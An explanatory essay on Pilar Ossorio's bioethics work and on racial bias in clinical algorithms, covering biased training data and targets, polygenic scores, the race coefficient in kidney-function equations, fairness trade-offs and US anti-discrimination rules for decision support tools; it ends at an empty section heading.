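# Pilar Ossorio on bias, race and fairness in clinical algorithms

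## Pilar Ossorio's work and how a clinical algorithm becomes biased

A clinical algorithm is a rule, an equation or a trained model that turns a patient's data into an estimate of risk or a recommendation about care. Hospitals use these algorithms to help diagnose patients, predict their outcomes and identify those who need extra follow-up. An algorithm is biased when its predictions are less accurate, or mean something different, for one group of patients than for another. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has written on race and human genetic variation since the early 2000s and on medical software since 2018. Both subjects bear on how algorithms treat patients of different races.

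Ossorio trained as a scientist before she studied law. Her staff page at the Morgridge Institute, a private biomedical research centre, lists a Stanford doctorate in microbiology and immunology (1990), three years of postdoctoral work at Yale and a law degree from the University of California (1997). According to a career profile from the institute, she studied the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* before becoming interested in ethics in 1993, when she served on the bioethics working group of President Clinton's health care task force. She later worked for the federal programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of human genomics, and was a director at the American Medical Association's Institute for Ethics. In some of her early bioethics work, she examined how researchers should define race, ethnicity and ancestry as variables. Between 2005 and 2010 she consulted in the court case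 over scientists' use of DNA from the Havasupai Tribe of Arizona in studies that the tribe had not approved. She now leads the ethics programme at Morgridge and holds a professorship at Wisconsin. She also developed an ethics class for data scientists, based on case studies, that many Wisconsin students in biomedical engineering, biostatistics, public health and bioinformatics have to take.

Only a small part of her published work concerns algorithms. Her 2005 article on the HapMap Project, an international effort to map human genetic variation, which she wrote alone, is about racial categories in genetics. "Clines Without Classes" (2014), a joint paper, is also about how to describe human variation. "The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures" (2018), written with the legal scholar Barbara Evans, deals mainly with regulation. "Do No Harm" (2019),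 a roadmap for building clinical models, has many authors and includes a short passage on bias. "Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data" (2023), also co-written, is about data ethics in general. The UW Law Digital Repository's list of her writings, which runs from 2011 to 2024, includes no article whose declared subject is algorithmic bias. The nearest is "Polygenic risk in a diverse world", dated 5 February 2021.

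Her most direct statements on bias are in talks and short pieces. The National Academies' *An Examination of Emerging Bioethical Issues in Biomedical Research* (2020) records a Washington workshop where she spoke in February 2020. In October 2021 she gave a lecture called "Justice in Machine Learning/AI for Health Care" at a public science conference in Minnesota. The abstract, in Gustavus Adolphus College's *Nobel Conference 57* (2021), lists as its topics how social biases become encoded in medical software, how to reduce them, and how the same software might expose unfairness already present in a health system. "For the most part, technologies are neither evil nor good," she told the conference, according to Gustavus Adolphus College's *RECAP* (2021), adding that the task is to shape the institutions that use them. These remarks are brief, and others have explained the mechanics of bias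 at greater length.

### Four routes to bias

A model learns from past records, called training data, by finding which patient characteristics went with which outcomes. If the records contain few members of some group, the model will fit the majority's patterns and apply them to everyone. The Framingham Heart Study, for decades a main source of heart-risk scores, drew its participants from one racially homogeneous Massachusetts town. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, note that its scores can lead doctors both to over-treat and to under-treat patients from certain ethnic minorities. They add that underrepresentation does no harm where the majority's pattern also holds for the minority. But developers cannot assume that it holds, and a dataset with few minority patients gives them little evidence for checking.

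Adding patients to a dataset does not fix records that are themselves skewed. A first-person essay published by the Morgridge Institute (2018), evidently written by Ossorio, describes a hypothetical model for identifying what puts heart patients at risk of dying within five years of treatment. According to the essay, doctors diagnose heart disease much later in women than in men and often recommend different treatment for similar conditions. Even if women made up half of the dataset, the problem would remain, because a first diagnosis marks a later stage of illness in a woman's record than in a man's. At the 2020 workshop, Ossorio said that such inequalities arise in society outside medicine, in access to care (insurance, or distance from a clinic), and within the health care system itself.

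The target, the outcome a model is trained to predict, is a separate source of error. The best-known case is a commercial Optum algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help managing their illnesses. Its developers wanted to predict need and used future cost as a proxy. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need even when it predicted their cost correctly. Obermeyer, in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients flagged for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the algorithm's cost predictions could not have exposed the bias, because they were accurate. It came to light because Black patients turned out to be sicker than white patients with the same score.

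Paulus and Kent call this label bias, and one of their examples shows how it can reinforce itself. Suppose developers train a model on deaths in intensive care across many hospitals, and doctors use it to judge when further treatment is futile. Some of the hospitals give poorer or less aggressive care, and more of their patients die. The model attributes those deaths to the kind of patient such hospitals admit. Doctors elsewhere then withdraw care from similar patients earlier, more of those patients die, and the next round of data appears to confirm the prediction. The proper target would be mortality under ideal care, which no hospital can record.

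Ossorio's workshop remarks suggest one reason developers settle for poor targets. She said that a company that wants to improve software for interpreting laboratory tests needs to know what happened to the patients, but the health care provider generally has that information, not the laboratory, and the outcomes that matter may take years to appear. In her experience, many companies do not fully understand the scope or context of health data, and an algorithm built without that understanding can be "inherently biased" or clinically useless.

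Proxies for race are harder to identify. A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for an unmeasured one, as a postcode can stand in for race, so deleting the race column from a dataset does not remove the proxies. Paulus and Kent give the example of COMPAS, software used in criminal courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but it still gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white ones, even among people who did not go on to reoffend. Almost any variable can correlate with race, and a complex model can in effect infer race from many weakly correlated variables. Correlation alone is not a defect, however, since a variable such as blood pressure may differ on average between groups and still be a cause of stroke in all of them. An input such as "previous hospital admissions" is more troubling, because it reflects illness among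 people who can easily get to a hospital but partly reflects access among people who cannot.

A sound model can also fail when a hospital uses it in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the workshop two examples. A program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed well at the hospital that supplied its training images but worse at another, because it relied on features particular to the first hospital's images, such as text printed on the film. An early-warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, relied on whether doctors had ordered a blood test for lactate. Developers trained it on records from 2011 to 2013, and it did well in 2014. In 2015 a new federal reporting rule led hospitals to order the test far more often, and false alarms multiplied. Neither example is about race, but hospitals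 serve different populations, so a model that performs poorly in new settings will often be least accurate for patients at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

### What an overall figure can hide

A model biased by any of the four routes can still have a good average score. In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients who have a disease, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model detects the disease in 90% of group A (810 people) and 60% of group B (60 people). That makes 870 of the 1,000 patients, so the hospital reports a sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a test detects) of 87%.

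That figure is an average weighted by group size, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60%, so group B has little effect on it. The model misses 40% of sick patients in group B, four times the 10% it misses in group A. Group B has a tenth of the sick patients but nearly a third of the missed ones, 40 out of 130. The average can even rise while the gap widens. If a revised model detected 92% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B, overall sensitivity would rise to 87.8%, and a developer who looked only at that number would choose the revision.

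Reporting results by group exposes the problem if the groups are large enough. With 100 sick patients in group B, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With only ten, the margin would be about thirty, and the hospital could not tell a serious gap from chance. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Ossorio told the workshop that vendors often license their algorithms under terms that restrict how anyone may study them, and that some treat the development data as a trade secret.

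### Polygenic risk scores

Genetics offers the clearest measured case of unrepresentative data. A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of many thousands of people with and without the disease and give each variant *j* a weight, β_j. A patient's score is then the sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ, where x_j is the number of copies of variant *j* the patient carries (zero, one or two).

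The weights in a polygenic score come from studies whose participants have been overwhelmingly of European ancestry. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* (2019) covers the first decade of polygenic scoring, from 2008 to 2017, when 67% of studies included only participants of European ancestry, another 19% included only East Asians, and 3.8% were in African, Hispanic or Indigenous groups. An estimate from about 2019 put the European share of all participants in genome-wide studies at 79%, and *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* (2023) put it at 95.2% by February 2023. These two figures are good evidence that the imbalance did not shrink much, but only weak evidence that it grew, because different counting methods may explain part of the rise.

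*Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that, across 17 body measurements and blood traits, polygenic scores were 2.5 times less accurate in East Asian populations than in European ones and 4.9 times less accurate in African populations. At that rate, a score that explained 10% of the variation in a trait among Europeans would explain about 2% among people of African ancestry. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe accuracy as declining gradually rather than dropping at the boundaries between racial groups.

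Several mechanisms probably contribute. Association studies are best at detecting variants that are common among their participants, so they miss variants that matter mostly in other populations. Many of the variants they do detect have no effect on the disease but sit near one that does, and the strength of that link differs between populations. Populations also live in different environments. Kaplan and Fullerton (2022), in *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics*, consider it unsettled how much each cause contributes.

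They also describe how a score can predict well for the wrong reason. If a genetic study of tea-drinking pools people from Liverpool and Paris, any variant more common in Liverpool will correlate with drinking tea. A score built from such variants will predict tea-drinking, but only by detecting who is English, because the genes are a proxy for culture. Geneticists adjust for this statistically, but small leftover errors can accumulate over thousands of variants. One check is to compare siblings, since they share a household. Some scores, such as those for body mass index, still predict well among siblings, while others, such as those for educational attainment, lose much of their power.

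Larger and more varied studies would narrow the gap in accuracy. Kaplan and Fullerton doubt that such studies would reduce health inequality much, because they attribute most of it to racism, marginalisation and poverty. Clinics add another mismatch when they apply scores based on patients' self-reported race, which is a social identity and only loosely tracks genetic ancestry.

### Biased predictions and unfair decisions

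The faults described so far are in the prediction. Paulus and Kent use the word "bias" only for faults of this kind, which lie in the model, the data or the sampling and make an algorithm perform worse for some group. They apply "unfairness" to decisions, and only where people's interests conflict.

Paulus and Kent's test is whether a decision is "polar", meaning that the person being scored has a reason to want a high or a low score. A patient deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, simply wants a correct risk estimate, and so does the doctor. That decision is non-polar, and on their account it requires only an unbiased model. Allocating donor organs or intensive-care beds by score is polar, because every candidate is better off near the top of the list and one patient's gain is another's loss. A decision is also polar when a high score brings something unwelcome,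 such as quarantine or an investigation for child abuse. In polar decisions, people may still disagree about who should get what after bias has been removed from the predictions.

The dispute is hard to settle because two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict mathematically. One is that a test should have the same error rates in each group, and the other is that its results should indicate the same risk in each group. Unless its predictions are perfect, no test can do both when the groups fall ill at different rates. Paulus and Kent compare two groups of 100 people, one with 20 who will fall ill and one with 30. A test catches 80% of the future patients in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In the first group it flags 32 people, of whom 16 fall ill, so a flagged person has a 50% risk. In the second it flags 38, of whom 24 fall ill, so a flagged person has a 63% risk. To make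 that risk 50% in both groups while also keeping the risk among unflagged people equal, the test would have to wrongly flag about 39% of the healthy people in the second group.

Someone therefore has to choose, and the choice is not technical. Ossorio made a similar point at the workshop when she urged researchers and scholars to work out together which theory of fairness suits a given context, why they prefer it to another, and how to build it into software.

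The distinction between bias and unfairness is useful, but it classifies decisions rather than algorithms, and one algorithm can be used for both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent concede this in discussing the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses, where the patient needs it to be accurate, and to decide who gets priority for a transplant, where a patient may be better off if it is low.

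## Race as a variable: the HapMap Project and the kidney-function equation

Until 2021, the standard version of that kidney equation used race as an input. It gave a Black patient a higher estimate of kidney function than a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. Adjusting an algorithm's output according to a patient's recorded race is called race correction. Whether this correction is defensible depends partly on what a doctor can infer about a patient's body from their racial category. Ossorio addressed that question in a 2005 article about genetics.

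### Four groups that looked like three races

The HapMap Project aimed to record which genetic variants people tend to inherit together, so that researchers could search for disease genes more cheaply. Its first phase covered 270 people: Yoruba from Nigeria, Han Chinese, Japanese from in and around Tokyo, and Mormons from Utah whose samples a French laboratory already held. In *Race, Genetic Variation, and the Haplotype Mapping Project* (2005), Ossorio writes that many people who heard this list took it to mean Black, Asian and White, and that some asked where the Native Americans were. She had expected some over-generalising, but its extent surprised her.

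The four groups differed in kind. The Yoruba share a tribe and a language, while Han people speak several languages, some of which differ more than Spanish and Italian do. Most scientists picture human genetic variation as a geographic gradient, and the organisers wanted to compare people from three distant points on it. Those points will look like three separate kinds if nobody samples the places in between. Beyond wanting distant points, the organisers chose places where they found willing scientists, funding and stored samples. Ossorio suggests that sampling people from Syria, Sri Lanka or Indonesia would have made the groups harder to interpret as races, but she also thinks it would have drawn other complaints. Critics could have said that the maps would help fewer people, or that rich countries were taking biological resources from poor ones.

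Ossorio's figures are evidence against the racial reading. About 85% of human genetic variation lies within any one population, and only 4 to 5% occurs mainly between continents. Any two people differ at roughly 0.1% of the genome, so the between-continent share is 5% of that, or about one position in 20,000. No variant occurs in everyone of one race and in nobody of another.

The percentages alone do not settle the matter, because software can combine small average differences at hundreds of positions to sort most people by the continent their ancestors came from. Ossorio accepts this but argues that other, equally valid analyses of the same data group people from different continents together or split one continent into several clusters, and that nothing in the data makes the continental grouping the important one. Her argument depends more on this point than on the 85% figure.

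She returned to the subject in "Clines Without Classes" (2014), written with co-authors including the sociologist Joan Fujimura and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The article responded to sociologists who took genetic clusters as evidence that race has a partly biological basis. It argued that human variation forms clines, which are gradual changes in a trait or a gene's frequency across a territory, and that the clusters depend on whom researchers sample and how they set up the software. The gradual loss of accuracy that Ding and colleagues later found in polygenic scores is consistent with this argument.

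### Real, social and biological in its effects

Ossorio thinks race can be real without being genetic, just as marriage, childhood and public school are. She therefore rejects the inference, which many people would make, that if race isn't genetic, it has no place in medicine. On her account, race consists of the meanings people attach to one another's appearance, ancestry, language or religion. These meanings vary with time and place, so someone may be white in the Bahamas and black in the United States, or white on a birth certificate and black on a death certificate.

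Race can affect the body even though it is a social category. In the United States, it influences where people live, which toxins they are exposed to, what food they can afford and whether they have health insurance. These conditions affect how diseases progress and how patients respond to drugs, so two groups can differ biologically even when their relevant genes are the same. Ossorio describes race in this sense as "a biological consequence, not a genetic cause". She adds that genes are probably the least important source of racial health disparities, though the article does not fully support this claim.

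Researchers who drop race because it is not genetic may therefore lose information about social causes of illness. If they keep it because it predicts well, that does not justify interpreting the prediction as genetic.

### The "binary trap"

In the early 2000s, researchers argued fiercely in medical journals about racial categories. Neil Risch and colleagues (2002) and Esteban Burchard and colleagues (2003) defended their wider use, arguing that self-reported race captures genetic differences that matter for disease and treatment, and that ignoring it would harm minority patients. Robert Schwartz, in a 2001 editorial, "Racial Profiling in Medical Research", called race biologically meaningless and wanted researchers to stop relying on it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) describes a similar split in a 2003 debate in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where opponents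 of using race argued that medicine's racist history made the likely harms greater than any small clinical benefit. The paper found that doctors still had no consensus seventeen years later.

Ossorio calls the choice between "always use race" and "never use race" a "binary trap". She concedes that racist assumptions can enter research along with racial categories, but argues that this doesn't rule out every use, because nobody could describe or understand such a racialised society without some concept of race. She recommends using race in a more educated and cautious way. She also borrows the idea of a "dilemma of difference" from the legal scholar Patricia King, in which researchers may have to study racial differences to reduce them, but doing so can reinforce the beliefs that sustain those differences.

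Ossorio warns enthusiasts that doctors and the public tend to turn a group average into a rule about everyone in the group. If white participants in a trial respond less well to a drug on average than Asian participants, some white patients will still respond better than some Asian patients, and for most outcomes people vary more within a racial group than between groups. She thinks US law contributes to the problem by requiring many federally funded studies to use official racial categories and, in some cases, to look for differences between them. Researchers then find differences but rarely design studies that could explain them.

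Ossorio accepts three uses of a race variable:

- as a stand-in for a cause that nobody can yet measure or has thought to measure;
- to assess the effects of racism and of unequal access to care;
- to capture a person's cumulative life experience, where researchers cannot separate it into distinct variables.

In each case, Ossorio asks what purpose the racial category serves and requires the scientist or doctor to justify using it. In her view, nobody should use race as a proxy for something measurable, or out of habit or convenience.

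In "Race and Genetics" (2005), Ossorio and the sociologist Troy Duster make the same case against a rule that researchers should always or never use racial variables, and call for standards on when and how to use them. They add that geneticists who studied criminal behaviour with DNA from police databanks would import the racial biases of policing and imprisonment into their results, the same fault as in the heart-disease records described earlier.

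The test is vague because Ossorio does not say how strong a justification must be, or whether "measurable" means measurable in principle or measurable at an ordinary clinic's prices. A use of race that passes one year may fail the next because a laboratory has introduced a new assay, and something similar happened with the kidney equation.

### The kidney-function equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Because measuring it directly is laborious, laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as filtration falls. They report the estimate, called eGFR, in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Creatinine also depends on muscle mass and diet, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels.

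For a man whose creatinine (Cr) is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 and 2021 equations from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (Cr ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, × 1.159 if the patient is Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (Cr ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives 56 before the race coefficient and 65 after it, while the 2021 equation gives 59. A result below 60 that lasts three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so his result is above the threshold under the old equation and just below it under the new one. For a white man of the same age and creatinine, the result rises from 56 to 59.

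Ossorio's article does not discuss kidney equations, so applying her test to them extends her argument and is not her own conclusion. In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had, on average, better filtration at a given creatinine level, and the race coefficient corrected for that without identifying the cause. It therefore began as a stand-in for something unmeasured, which Ossorio allows. But it applied a group average to every individual and treated a fluid social label as a fixed bodily trait. If a Bahamian clinic recorded a patient as white and an American one recorded the same patient as Black, the two results would differ by 16%. There was also a measurable alternative in cystatin C, a blood protein that tracks filtration with much less influence from muscle. The race coefficient fails Ossorio's test if a laboratory can offer the cystatin C test, but if it can't, the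 answer depends on how the ambiguous word "measurable" is interpreted.

Critics objected mainly to the consequences. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) reports that because of the race variable, fewer Black patients were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, referred to a specialist, given appropriate drugs or evaluated for a transplant. Before the new equation existed, many hospitals responded by giving every patient the estimate meant for non-Black patients. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024), a review of seven disputed algorithms, reports that this slightly increased diagnoses among Black adults, but also made Black patients look sicker than they probably were and may have led to wrong diagnoses.

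Sources disagree about whether the old equation was accurate. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* repeats the charge that it systematically overestimated Black patients' kidney function, while Coots and colleagues call it largely accurate. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published the 2021 equations, compared estimates with measured filtration, and their figures partly support both views. The 2009 equation overestimated filtration in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. Deleting the race coefficient alone produced an underestimate of 7.1. The new creatinine equation underestimates by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates by 3.9 in everyone else, so removing race redistributed the error between groups without eliminating it. Adding cystatin C reduces the error, and Coots and colleagues judge the resulting race-free estimates approximately calibrated, meaning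 that they match measured values on average in each group.

The coefficient also delayed some Black patients' progress toward a kidney transplant. In the United States, an adult can start accruing waiting time for a donor kidney once the eGFR falls to 20. With the coefficient, a Black patient reached 20 only when the figure without it had dropped to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159). The national transplant network barred race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it had hospitals recalculate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the coefficient had held back. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained credit for an average of two more years of waiting.

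That is a large change in access for those patients, but it did not increase the supply of kidneys. In 2021 the average wait was five years, and more than half of listed candidates could expect to die or leave the list before receiving a transplant. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want more equal allocation, even if it sometimes puts a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker white one. They want policymakers to make that choice openly, because an equation altered to equalize allocation will also be inaccurate when doctors use it for diagnosis or treatment. Their point is sound, but it does not justify the old coefficient, whose errors made Black patients lose their place in the queue.

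### Whether leaving race out is enough

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026 medical societies had removed race from standard tools for lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean, as well as kidney function. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for the risks of chest surgery and of osteoporotic fractures, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would unfairly burden underserved patients.

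Lung function shows how an assumption about race can survive the removal of the variable. A breathing test means little until a doctor compares it with the result expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations had separate expectations for racial groups, with lower ones for Black people. The 2022 replacement averages the groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measure how far the new expectation has moved from the old Black figure towards the old white one:

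φ = (new − old Black) ÷ (old white − old Black)

If the old figures were 3.0 litres for a Black man and 3.5 for a comparable white man, a new figure of 3.31 would give φ = 0.62. They found about the same value for Black adults in US survey data from 2007 to 2012. Using the new equation therefore amounts to assuming that 62% of the gap comes from harmful exposures such as pollution and that the rest is harmless. That percentage is a result of the averaging, not a deliberate choice. If the true share is higher, doctors will miss disease in some Black patients, and if it is lower, they will diagnose disease in some healthy ones.

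Whether it is better for an equation to err high or low also depends on how it is used. A lower expected value can delay a Black patient's diagnosis, but it can help a Black applicant pass a fitness test for a job. In 1978 the US workplace safety regulator required a race adjustment in its cotton-dust rules to prevent employers from turning Black applicants away. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes an alternative to race adjustment that is close to Ossorio's test. Researchers identify individual characteristics that account for the difference between groups, build models without the racial variable, and check them against the race-adjusted equation in other populations.

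Leaving race out of an algorithm can make predictions worse for the group the omission was meant to protect. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, modelled ten-year risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults. Black participants had higher rates of the cancer than white participants, but they were less likely to report a family history of it and more likely not to know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for white participants and by only 2% for Black participants, probably in large part because the records for Black participants were less reliable. A model without race applied the same estimate to both groups and underestimated Black participants' risk. When race was added, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, but the model's overall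 ability to rank Black participants by risk barely improved. Race served here as a marker of data quality, so better family histories would make it less necessary.

Adding race can also have the opposite effect. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race left overall performance unchanged but cut sensitivity among Black emergency patients from 53.5% to 43.2%. Out of 100 Black patients whom the hospital went on to admit, the model would have flagged about 43 instead of 54. The difference between the cancer and admission results may come from what the models predict. Cancer is a disease, but admission is a decision by hospital staff, so a model that uses race can reproduce any past reluctance to admit Black patients.

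The proxies for race described earlier include routine vital signs. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues trained models to predict intensive-care patients' recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 white patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74, which means that, given one patient from each group, it would correctly identify which was which 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

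Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the finger and whose readings vary with skin colour. Without the blood-pressure data, the models scored 0.72 when they used oximeter readings with heart and breathing rates, and 0.60 when oxygen measured in arterial blood replaced the oximeter readings. Race can therefore be partly recovered from routine data, but this does not establish that a model built to predict death or sepsis would use it. A race-free model can still reproduce a measurement error that differs by race, because it has no race variable to correct the error.

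Developers can instead force predictions to be more alike across groups. Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction*, compared this approach with omitting race. Constraining the models made them better at ranking Black and white patients against one another but made their risk estimates less accurate within each group. The race-free models fell in between. Engelhard and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the intended clinical use, which Paulus and Kent's distinction between polar and non-polar decisions also implies.

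Coots and colleagues tried to measure how much patients benefit from the accuracy that race adds to a clinical model. They note that supporters of including race say it makes decisions more accurate for every group, while opponents say it presents race as biology and encourages racialised treatment. Using survey data on about 18,000 people, they built two simple models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race was badly calibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for white people. Yet both models gave the same screening advice for 94% of people, and most of the rest were so close to the threshold that screening made little difference to them. They estimated that including race increased the total benefit of screening by 0.2%.

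That usefully corrects arguments from accuracy alone, but it relies on a simplified measure of benefit that leaves out any harm from using race. It also applies to a blood test that anyone can have, whereas patients compete for scarce organs, and a few points on an estimate can change who receives one.

Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 US adults and found that 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to want race excluded (about 29% and 30%, against 17%). Asked about a hypothetical cancer calculator, 8.8% were uncomfortable with race as an input, 22.3% with zip code and 39.3% with income. Zip code and income are common substitutes for race; the new US cardiovascular equations, for instance, dropped race and offer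 a zip-code index of deprivation.

Discomfort with the use of race rose to 31.3% if the doctor used it without asking and was only 8.3% if the doctor explained how and why. Ossorio demanded that scientists and doctors justify their use of race to colleagues and critics. These respondents evidently wanted to hear the justification too, but only 8.6% said anyone had ever told them their race had played a part in a medical decision.

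## Discrimination law and an algorithm that allocates intensive-care beds

In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, Evans and Ossorio (2018) describe software that continuously mines the records of a hospital's intensive-care patients to learn which attributes predict a good outcome. For a new patient, Mary, the software predicts whether intensive care is likely to help or be futile, then recommends what to do. If only one bed is free, the recommendation may influence whether the bed goes to Mary or to another patient, Sue.

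Evans and Ossorio ask what would happen if such software favoured white men because outcomes data show that "they do better". Nobody would have to program that preference. They note that loan-approval algorithms can discriminate through neutral-looking proxies for race, ethnicity or gender, such as zip codes. In this short passage, they credit the problem of scarce beds to I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues, and the point about neutral criteria to Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. Evans and Ossorio do not apply discrimination law to the case, so the legal analysis below extends their example.

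### Ten beds and twenty patients

White men might do better in the data only because they received better care. But favouring the patients who do better can be a mistake even when every prediction is accurate. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has ten free beds for ten patients in group A and ten in group B. In group A, 80% survive with intensive care and 70% without it. In group B, 70% survive with it and 40% without it.

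Software that ranks patients by their predicted survival in intensive care gives all ten beds to group A. Software that ranks them by benefit, meaning how much intensive care raises their chance of survival, gives all ten to group B, because the increase is 30 percentage points in group B and 10 in group A. A lottery that reserves five beds for each group produces a result between these two.

| Rule | Beds (A, B) | Expected survivors in A | Expected survivors in B | Total |
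|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by survival | 10, 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Lottery, five beds each | 5, 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Rank by benefit | 0, 10 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Without intensive care, 11 of the 20 patients would live. The ten beds therefore save three lives if the hospital ranks patients by benefit, but only one if it ranks them by survival. The survival ranking does worse because the software predicts who will be alive afterwards, which is a poor target when the hospital wants to know whom a bed would help.

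The benefit of intensive care is much harder to predict than survival, because a hospital's records show how each patient fared with intensive care or without it, but not both. Doctors also did not admit patients at random. They may have turned away some as too sick to save and others as too well to need a bed. A survival model is easier to build because a developer can train it on admitted patients alone.

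### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose groups A and B are racial groups and the software has no race variable.

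A patient from group B would struggle to prove disparate treatment, which requires showing that the hospital adopted the survival ranking because of the people it would exclude. Paulus and Kent, who discuss disparate treatment as a causal idea of fairness, point out that observational data cannot establish such causes without unverifiable assumptions. Admission records alone would therefore rarely be enough.

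Disparate impact fits the case better. In the last step of the test, according to the law firm Pillsbury, once a hospital has offered a legitimate reason for a practice, the practice is unlawful only if an equally effective alternative would have a less disproportionate effect, or if the reason is a pretext for intentional discrimination. Here the hospital's reason would be to save lives. But the lottery saves 13 lives, compared with 12 under the survival ranking, and divides the beds evenly, so the survival ranking fails the test.

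The benefit ranking gives group A no beds, and patients in that group could bring the same kind of claim. They would probably lose, because neither of the other rules saves as many people. This result depends on the invented figures, and a real hospital and its critics would argue about whether the benefit estimates were correct.

A hospital that noticed the imbalance might instead reserve beds by race, as the lottery in the example does, but that would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment. Paulus and Kent trace this conflict to two aims within discrimination law: protecting individuals from biased decisions (anticlassification) and reducing inequality between groups (antisubordination). An ordinary lottery among all twenty patients would avoid the problem because it ignores race, and it would also save 13 people on average. Ranking by benefit would avoid it too, if clinical measurements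 can identify who benefits.

### Section 1557 and its rule on decision support tools

The main US statute against discrimination in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the statute to "patient care decision support tools". The current text, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), defines such a tool as anything, automated or not, that a hospital or other covered body uses to support clinical decisions, so it includes paper flowcharts as well as trained models. The rule binds the hospital that uses a tool, but binds the company that sells it only if that company also receives federal health funding.

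The rule has prohibited hospitals from discriminating through these tools since July 2024. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify any tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The duty to search does not cover the kind of model that worried Evans and Ossorio, one that uses zip codes but no protected trait, although the general prohibition still applies. An intensive-care model would probably be covered anyway, because it would almost certainly use the patient's age. The hospital would then have to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, and the wording does not limit that risk to age discrimination. On this reading, whether the duty protects a Black patient from racial discrimination could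 depend on whether the model uses age.

In January 2025 the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained how it understood these duties in *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). In one example, which is close to the bed-allocation case, a hospital decides who gets emergency care in a crisis by using a flowchart that scores patients on their likely response to life-saving treatment. The office warned that this may be discriminatory if it screens out disabled people without assessing them individually or allowing for the extra time they may need to respond.

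Another example is the old kidney equation. Hospitals still using it had to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black did not lose referrals or places on the transplant list because of it, for instance by adopting the race-free version. The office also cited the pulse oximeter as an example, though it has no race input in the ordinary sense, so the office seems to have read the duties more broadly than their wording requires.

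Under the letter, a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small practice. Suggested measures include auditing the tools while they are in use, telling patients about tools that pose a risk, and letting staff override and report suspect recommendations.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights sent this letter in the last days of the Biden administration. A year later it withdrew several older documents, listed in its *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026), but not this letter. This does not show that the current leadership follows the letter.

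### Where enforcement stands in 2026

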